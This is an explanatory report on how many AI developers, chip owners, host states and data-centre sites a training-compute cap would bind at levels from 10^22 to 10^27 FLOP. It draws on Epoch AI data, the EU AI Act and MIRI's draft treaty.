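# How many developers, states and data centres a training-compute cap would bind at each level

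## What it means for a training cap to bind someone

A training cap is a legal limit on how much arithmetic anyone may use to train a single AI model. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by running data through the model and adjusting the numbers after each pass. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on specialised chips. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24.

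For scale, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators use compute because they cannot measure a model's dangerous abilities, their main concern, until the model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list the advantages of this measure. Compute roughly tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders may be able to check it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so a compute rule falls on the developers with the most money. This last advantage holds only if the threshold is high enough to cover just a few very rich companies, since a low threshold would also cover universities, start-ups and anyone with a modest rack of chips.

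### Forbidden runs and reportable runs

A training cap forbids training above its level, while a reporting threshold allows it on conditions. The EU's AI Act sets a reporting threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that figure has "high-impact capabilities", and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, after which it may continue.

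The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to declare the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring. They could carry out smaller runs without permission. The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so it covers later fine-tuning as well as initial training.

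A developer above a reporting threshold has extra duties, whereas one above a cap has to stop or build something smaller. But a cap also affects organisations that would never break it. Nobody can trust a ban on large runs unless someone checks that the chips capable of such runs are being used for something else, so the owners of those chips have to submit to checks even if they have never trained a model. A cap may therefore stop very few developers but inconvenience many chip owners, and quoting only one of these numbers makes almost any cap seem either negligible or far too burdensome.

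### One run, several parties

A training run often involves four separate parties. The developer trains the model. The chip owner holds the hardware and may rent it out. The site operator runs the building, including its power and cooling. The host state has legal authority over the land under the building.

The developer and the data centre that a cap would bind can be in different countries, as a rental deal in Indonesia shows. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 server racks holding 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for about $100 million, once it had a customer for them. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the customer, the AI start-up INF Tech, is based in Shanghai. The reports concern rented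 computing power and do not identify a particular training run. But if INF Tech used all the chips to train one model for 90 days, the run could reach about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. This assumes that each Blackwell chip is no faster than its predecessor, the H100.

If a Chinese developer crossed the cap using Indosat's chips in Indonesia, who counted as bound would depend on the method of counting. A list of developers would include the Chinese company, while a list of chip owners would include Indosat, an Indonesian phone company that has trained nothing. A survey of chips in China would miss the run, and Indonesia would have a site to inspect but no developer to regulate. If Indosat leased space in someone else's data centre, the site operator would be a fourth party to count, after the developer, the chip owner and the host country.

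AI developers commonly rent the computing power they train on. VOI's *Chinese Tech Giants Divert AI Model Training Abroad To Access Nvidia Chips* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their newest language models in leased data centres in South-East Asia. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic each rent most of their computing power from several cloud companies, which also serve many other customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, counts rented chips under the cloud company in *AI Chip Owners*, so its figures cannot serve as a list of developers. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that a map of machines does not show who uses them either.

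Sites and clusters also need separate counts. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one training run. A site is a physical location, usually a data centre, that may hold several clusters. Published data do not always separate the two. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) treats the chips on one continuous campus as a cluster, which is closer to a site, and adds a new record whenever an upgrade raises performance by more than 20%. One campus can therefore fill several rows of the dataset, so counting rows overstates the number of sites an inspector must visit.

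### Crossed, able and covered

For any line, three counts matter.

- **Crossed**: those who have already trained a model above the line.
- **Able**: those with enough chips to do so within 90 days.
- **Covered**: those whom someone must monitor because they might.

The first count covers developers and is based on the record of past models. The second depends mostly on hardware, so it includes cloud companies that have no interest in training their own models. Developers who rent hardware are hard to classify in this count, because a start-up with money can become able to break the rule the day it signs a lease. The third depends on the design of the rule and on how much risk the rule-makers will tolerate. It will normally be the largest, because a monitor who watched only the owners able to break the rule in 90 days would miss anyone willing to take a year or to pool chips from two smaller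 clusters.

Ninety days is a reasonable convention, because Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

### From a limit in FLOP to a number of chips

To count who is able, one has to turn a quantity of arithmetic into a quantity of hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, multiplies four things to estimate training compute: the number of chips, the duration in seconds, each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and utilisation, the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the same formula gives the length of a run:

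days = training compute / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. Its peak speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits with which the chip stores each number; halving the digits roughly doubles the speed. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, but this assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips parameters that the developer has set to zero. According to a footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the peak for ordinary "dense" arithmetic is half that, which is 1,979 trillion, or nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation an H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s, or some 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

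Dividing each line by that number gives the first column of figures in the table. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

**H100 chips needed for one training run**

| Training compute (FLOP) | 90 days, 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 90 days, 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 90 days, 8-bit, 20% utilisation | 180 days, 8-bit, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.65 |
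| 10^23 | 13 | 26 | 33 | 6.5 |
| 10^24 | 130 | 260 | 325 | 65 |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 2,600 | 3,250 | 650 |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 26,000 | 32,500 | 6,500 |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 260,000 | 325,000 | 65,000 |

The number of chips needed to reach a cap is proportional to the cap, so a cap ten times lower takes a tenth of the chips. A developer needs a data centre so large that few companies can fill it to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only two ordinary eight-chip servers to reach 10^23.

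The first column assumes 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, settings that Scher and colleagues also use and call "realistic but optimistic". Erben and colleagues report that training language models typically achieves 20% to 60% utilisation, and that 16-bit precision was still the industry standard in 2025, at least among developers who publish their precision. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have taken 27 days at the first column's settings. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation it would have taken 68 days, which fits much better with the usual two to four months.

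The first column assumes an efficient developer and gives close to the minimum number of chips needed. That is probably the right direction for a regulator to err in, but a count of those able to train at each level, if based on this column, will include some who would struggle in practice. The adjustments multiply, so a developer that works at 16-bit precision and reaches only 20% utilisation needs five times as many chips, or 65 for 10^23 FLOP and 650,000 for 10^27.

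A longer training run needs fewer chips. A company in a commercial race wants its model quickly, but someone evading a cap may be content to wait. Over a full year, 32 H100s are enough for 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s would need. The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about an eighth of the 130 chips in the table, so it covers more actors than could reach 10^24 FLOP quickly. MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice it.

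Numerical precision affects how fast chips run much more than how the rules count their operations. The Commission tells companies to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, and *Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends the same. The draft treaty uses the higher of the raw number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's total under any of these rules, and it lets the same chips reach the cap in half the time.

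Few owners hold only H100s, so analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e. The draft treaty defines the unit by 16-bit speed, or by a score that weights speed by the number of bits used. The two methods agree closely for most recent chips but differ for chips with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed of those chips, so they count for about half as much as they would under the treaty.

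Holding enough chips also doesn't guarantee that an owner can use them all for one training run. The table is based on the assumption that each owner devotes every chip to a single run and that a fast enough network connects them. Google, for example, splits its chips between its own AI laboratory, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers. It could in principle use them all for one model, but at great commercial cost. Chips scattered across small sites are harder to combine, so an owner may have enough in total and still have no cluster that can do the work.

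### What a count may leave out

Any count of who has crossed a compute limit is a minimum, because companies do not announce every model and rarely publish how much compute they used. Outsiders can estimate the compute for a standard language model by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six, or they can work from the hardware using the formula above. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. An error of that size doesn't matter for a model at five times the limit, but it leaves room to dispute whether a model estimated to be just under the limit is actually under it.

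Post-training is a second source of error, because published estimates often omit it. It is the further training that follows the first long phase, for example to make a model better at reasoning. It used to be negligible, but Erben and colleagues put it at about a fifth of the total for DeepSeek-R1. At that ratio, a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training has used 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission's guidelines count post-training, along with the compute a developer spends on generating private synthetic data, including samples it discards. The draft treaty sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

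Erben and colleagues would not count compute spent on discarded branches, because it adds nothing to the finished model's parameters. The Commission likewise exempts exploratory research that yields only lessons for the staff. These exclusions make sense for judging a model but suit a cap less well, because an inspector watching a cluster cannot know in advance which runs the developer will discard. The draft treaty's definition of a training run has no exception for failed runs, so a developer that passed 10^24 FLOP and then abandoned the model would already have broken the ban.

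## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, the main designers of AI chips had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 130,000 H100s, so that stock could have supported about 150 such runs at once, or 150,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, if all of it had been available for training. Much of it is instead used to run chatbots or rank advertisements. The number of parties a cap would bind depends on who holds the chips and how many they hold.

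### The world stock

The figure of 20 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI works mainly from chip vendors' reported revenue and fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports. According to its *AI chip sales*, the estimate covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. The records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three, so they leave out older chips. The missing chips hardly matter for a cap at 10^27 FLOP, but they matter more at 10^23 FLOP, which roughly eighty of Nvidia's A100s, a chip from 2020, could reach in 90 days.

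Many of the 20 million H100e sold were not yet running at the end of 2025. Vendors record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may then wait weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold was therefore in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, and inspections limited to working data centres would have missed it.

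The stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts average growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one-year growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold. The two recent rates are consistent, because when sales grow at a steady rate, the total sold to date eventually grows at the same rate.

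If growth continues at 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100e of December 2025 would become about 50 million by December 2026. A fixed cap would thus have to cover more than twice as many chips each year. Broadcom, which makes Google's in-house AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e in one quarter of 2026, a tenth of all the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The percentages in the rest of this section mostly describe December 2025. They should stay accurate for longer than the absolute numbers, since the largest shares have changed by only a few percentage points a year.

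### Owners

According to Epoch AI, five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that is TPUs, which Google designs for itself, while the other four had bought mostly from Nvidia. Meta owned about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners, and their share has been falling.

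That leaves about 24% of the stock, or nearly 5 million H100e. Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, had about 550,000 of these in its two main data centres. More than 4 million remain. CoreWeave and other smaller cloud companies own some of them and, by elimination, start-ups, universities, governments and ordinary businesses own the rest. Epoch AI groups most of these owners as "Other".

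The lack of detail matters more for a low cap than for a high one. Four million H100e can make up at most about 30 clusters of 130,000, the size needed for 10^27 FLOP, and a cluster that large is hard to overlook. The same chips could make up about 30,000 clusters of 130, which is enough for 10^24 FLOP. The real number is certainly lower, since many of the chips sit in bigger clusters. But most of the owners that only a low cap would cover are in the category Epoch AI knows least about.

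Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It focuses on who controls the chips more than who holds legal title, and these can be different parties. Outside investors or the data centre's developer may own part of the hardware through a joint venture, as they do at some of xAI's data centres and will at Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. A treaty that imposed duties on "the owner" would have to specify which of these parties the term covers, or inspectors might be directed to a financing vehicle instead of the company that controls the chips.

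#### Chips that smugglers took to China

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e that had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the quantity of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two of them, concerning employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 250,000. Epoch AI reduced the total somewhat because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter. Second, it multiplied the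 number of Chinese grey-market vendors by the volume that each one handles. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000.

The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but both rest on weak evidence about what goes undetected. Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate from 10% to 80%, and based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The world total already includes these chips because Nvidia sold them, but they are counted under the wrong owner. Counting the median quantity as Chinese would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 9%, which would still leave Chinese companies far behind Google.

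For a low cap, the size of each sale is a bigger problem than the total sold. Epoch AI cites a New York Times report in which one vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order of that size is far too small for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but if the chips are H100s, it is about twice what a developer needs to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a list of owners gives little information about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had available, whoever owned it. The table's last column compares each median estimate with the 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the time.

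**Computing power available to five developers, December 2025**

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

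The medians for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating stock. If chips take six months to install instead of three, the operating stock is 12 million and the five have 51% of it. This is why Epoch AI says they "probably" had less than half.

The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI has published the total power of the data centres it rents (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's hardware specifications. Reports of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing lead to a similar estimate. For Anthropic, one of the main pieces of evidence is an internal memo in which OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because the company mostly used its own data centres in Memphis, whose size Epoch AI knows fairly well.

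Google's and Meta's figures are harder to estimate because each company uses one pool of chips for many purposes. Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. That half includes some business customers' use of DeepMind's models, and the other half also serves products unrelated to DeepMind, so DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. Meta runs large models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that these used about as many chips as its frontier AI work.

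Epoch AI does not fully break down how the remaining chips are used, but its likely candidates are recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and AI for images, audio or biology. Some of these chips also serve the leading developers indirectly. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. Counting such arrangements for OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the leading developers' share of the world's stock by up to 5 percentage points.

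These estimates cover all uses of computing power, so they are well above what a developer normally devotes to training, which is what the cap would limit. OpenAI, for example, divided its computing power about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and the combined work of research and training. The estimates also include no Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the researchers began with five American companies because they knew that part of the industry better and believe those five had the most computing power.

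Chips can also change users without moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100e that SpaceXAI had been using. That is enough computing power for about two 90-day training runs at 10^27 FLOP.

Anthropic and OpenAI are likely to take a larger share of the stock. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. An illustration by Epoch AI suggests that this concentration would not make monitoring easier. If the two companies start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they have about 40% after two and a half years. But the computing power outside the two companies has by then grown more than elevenfold, and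 someone enforcing a low cap would have to monitor all of it.

### Host states

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) counts AI users in nearly 150 countries. People can use a chatbot without chips nearby, and the chips are in far fewer places. The newest evidence is a database of chip imports that Epoch AI launched in October 2026 and updated in November, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes for itself), and the remaining 18% in all other countries combined.

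Before this database existed, the usual source was the cluster dataset that accompanied *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI used it to estimate that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of capacity, China 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The two sources rank countries in the same order but use quite different methods. To build the cluster dataset, the researchers searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract the names of machines from the results, and then looked up each machine by hand. They also drew on existing lists of supercomputers and on marketplaces for rented chips. This method finds the clusters that somebody has chosen to publicise. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset, which has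 over 500 clusters, covered 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. It has since replaced the dataset with a database of individual data centres.

Multiplying 500 by five or ten would not give a reliable count of the world's clusters, because the dataset includes planned and retired machines and nobody knows whether the missing clusters resemble the ones in it. Epoch AI believed that the overall distribution was still broadly representative. This is doubtful for China, where organisations publish less about their hardware, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) therefore treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

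Import data are probably the better guide to country shares, since customs offices record shipments whether or not the buyer announces them. But a shipment can move on to another country after it arrives. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This example also shows that customs records can include chips missing from a list of legal owners. Such omissions may explain why China has about 10% of the world's computing power by location but only a little over 5% by ownership. The median estimate for smuggling would account for most of that gap.

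The change in the share of the stock outside the United States and China matters most for the number of states under a cap. If that share is 18%, rather than the older dataset's 10%, the other host states have nearly twice as much hardware. Of the 20 million H100e in December 2025, they would have 3.6 million instead of 2 million.

At least ten states host documented AI clusters: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Indonesia. The true number of host states is higher, perhaps much higher if a single rack of servers counts as a cluster, and governments are adding to it.

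### What government-backed projects add

Many governments have begun to pay for their own AI hardware and models to depend less on American and Chinese companies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 185 such projects as of mid-2026. About 110 of them (59%) involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

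The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten largest spenders account for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals include announced ambitions as well as money already spent, so they are a poor measure of working hardware.

Government projects have not so far reversed the shift towards private ownership. In the cluster dataset, the private sector's share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI, because private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. Government projects therefore barely change the number of parties that a cap at 10^27 FLOP would bind. At lower levels they add new states, and often public bodies that have never thought of themselves as AI developers.

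With government support, a South Korean group of companies and universities led by SK Telecom trained a language model called A.X K1 from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. The model uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token, and its training data came to about 10 trillion tokens. If the developers went through the data once, the usual rule of multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a fifth of the EU's threshold but twice the level that the draft treaty would ban. CNAS knows of 21 government-backed projects to train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

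The same project's chips must have achieved between 10% and 16% of their peak speed, far below the 50% assumed in the first column of the previous section's chip table. This estimate is based on a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP over about 73 days at 8-bit precision, on H200s, which perform arithmetic as fast as H100s. A competent national project may therefore need several times the minimum number of chips.

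Much smaller projects could fall within the treaty's monitoring rules. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for AI servers, storage and other equipment that African researchers will share. It has not disclosed how many chips it will buy, but at the price Indosat paid in Indonesia, about $43,000 per Blackwell chip, a tenth of the grant would pay for nine or ten. One Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's cluster dataset, so nine would exceed the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s.

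American companies supply much of this hardware. Nvidia's chips are in 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and more than three-fifths of all projects have a disclosed foreign partner, usually an American one. A government may own the building and the servers but still depend on a foreign company for all the chips.

### Sites

AI computing capacity is much less concentrated by site than by owner. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held about 500,000 H100e, and the two Colossus data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 between them. These were among the world's largest AI sites, but together they held only 7–9% of operating capacity. Holding 16 million H100e would take 32 campuses the size of Project Rainier, and few sites are anywhere near that large.

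The table gives some documented examples from further down the scale, which are not a representative sample. Blackwell cluster sizes are converted at 2.5 H100e per chip.

**Sizes of selected AI sites and clusters**

| Site or cluster | Host state | Approximate size (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier | United States | 500,000 |
| Colossus 1 | United States | 300,000 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | 10,000 |
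| Indosat's Blackwell racks | Indonesia | 5,800 |
| SK Telecom's training cluster | South Korea | 1,500 |
| Adastra2, a public supercomputer partition | France | 110 |

One inspection of Project Rainier would cover as much computing power as inspections of about 4,500 sites like Adastra2. All six clusters are large enough for the draft treaty to require monitoring.

The largest Chinese sites appear to be much smaller than the largest American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia as one of China's largest. It has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, now the world's largest AI data centre. SpaceX has been expanding Colossus 2 towards 1.4 million H100e. If it has reached that size, Horinger has around 100,000 H100e.

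Public information about data centres falls off quickly as they get smaller. Epoch AI's database, which draws partly on satellite images, covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. Satellite images can show a campus that needs its own electrical substation, but they would not reveal Adastra2, which draws about 37 kilowatts, roughly as much as thirty American homes, and stands inside an existing computing centre in Montpellier. Adastra2 is on the public record because the French state paid for it and its operators wanted researchers to apply for time on it. A private company with 112 chips has no such reason to announce them.

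The list of states with very large sites may soon grow. The 2025 dataset includes planned campuses of at least a gigawatt in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, France and India. The biggest, in Abu Dhabi, would have about 20 million H100e by 2030, as much as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Epoch AI derived most of these sizes from the power capacity that backers announced, and calls them very rough. Developers also often scale back or cancel such plans. But if even one of these campuses is built on the planned scale, a cap at 10^27 FLOP will need inspectors in a country that might have needed none under today's distribution of chips.

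## A cap at 10^27 FLOP and the few developers able to reach it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap at this level in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI more capable than people. Under his proposal, governments would prohibit any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s in use, and only an international agreement could lift the ban.

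The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s and the training cap of 10^27 FLOP correspond to machines of roughly the same size. About 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation deliver 10^20 useful FLOP/s and would perform 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Aguirre defines a model's speed as the computation behind each new output, divided by the time between outputs. On this definition, two strangers' conversations with a chatbot should count separately because they do not affect each other, so the limit would bind only a system that devotes some 100,000 H100s to a single task. But he also suggests the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. By that looser measure, the half of OpenAI's chips that served customers in 2025 had a peak speed of about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 17 times the limit.

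The proposal also covers organisations far too small to break the cap. Developers would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 500 H100s at 8-bit precision or 1,000 at 16-bit, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. SK Telecom's 1,500 H100e in South Korea would need this permission, even though they would take more than 20 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could form at most 40,000 clusters of 500, and in practice far fewer.

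### The largest known training runs

No developer has publicly crossed 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. Epoch AI still listed that run as the largest in 2026.

This count of zero is weak evidence about the newest models. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the record would have risen from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to more than 10^27 around the end of that year and nearly 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether growth has slowed sharply or at least one company has passed 10^27 FLOP without announcing it.

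Some developers disclose so little that Epoch AI could not estimate their training compute directly. To find models that might have used more than 10^25 FLOP, it looked for test scores matching those of models known to have used that much. Forecasters face the same difficulty in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question will be settled by a developer's own statement first, then by Epoch AI's estimates, then by expert opinion. A regulator with no better evidence would depend largely on developers to report their own breaches.

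Aguirre's accounting rules could also give a model a higher compute total than the usual estimates do. He includes the compute used to prepare training data and, for a model trained on a larger model's output, the compute used to train the larger model, but he excludes discarded trial models. If xAI used Grok 4 to generate the training data for a successor of the same size, the successor's total would reach 10^27 FLOP even though neither training run did so alone.

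### Developers and owners with enough chips

An efficient developer needs 130,000 H100e for a 90-day run, and an inefficient one needs 650,000. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's median estimates of the leading developers' computing power.

**Share of a developer's computing power needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, December 2025**

| Developer | Efficient run | Inefficient run |
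|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7% | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 41% |
| Anthropic | 11% | 55% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 13% | 65% |
| SpaceXAI | 21% | 106% |

All five developers were able to exceed 10^27 FLOP, even on the low estimates of their compute. Even the low estimate for SpaceXAI, 551,000 H100e, is more than four times what an efficient run of that size needs. This ability is recent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, which was too few, and 386,000 a year later.

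Amazon and Microsoft each own enough chips at a single site to reach 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, Amazon has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s at its Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Microsoft has the equivalent of 769,000 at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. It is harder to say whether either company could use enough of those chips to train its own model at that scale, because Anthropic uses New Carlisle and Microsoft shares Fairwater with OpenAI. Neither company publishes how much computing power it keeps for its own models.

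Three other cloud companies own enough hardware. Oracle has about a million H100e at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Fluidstack has 293,000 at Lake Mariner in New York State, and CoreWeave has about 290,000 across four documented sites. With these three, at least five developers and five cloud companies have the hardware. But this total counts some chips twice. The chips at New Carlisle count towards both Amazon's and Anthropic's capacity, although the two companies could not both use them for a full-scale run at the same time.

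The evidence on Chinese companies is much thinner. They had a little over a million H100e between them at the end of 2025, so at most about eight could have held 130,000 each. Huawei's two documented sites, at Horinger (81,000 H100e) and Wuhu (53,000), together put it just over that threshold. ByteDance and Alibaba train models in leased data centres in South-East Asia as well as in China. The largest known site in that region is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts it at 584,000 H100e and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Any developer that rented 22% of that site could reach the threshold.

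### Why able developers may not have crossed

A tenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could have reached 10^27 FLOP in about 67 days. But developers also need their chips to serve customers and do research. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models, and it finds the same pattern at other developers.

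Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a reason for this choice. Developers can use experiments to learn which training methods work before committing to a long, costly run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithms first. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect this was because xAI lacked its rivals' improved training methods.

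These reasons are commercial and could change within months. A developer that decided a larger run was worth the money would not need to buy more chips first, so regulators could not rely on a large purchase as a warning.

### Sites above 130,000 H100e

According to Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 1 became the first documented site to reach 130,000 H100e when xAI expanded it in February 2025. Twelve sites had passed that size by the end of 2025, and at least 25 had by early November 2026. All but one are in the United States.

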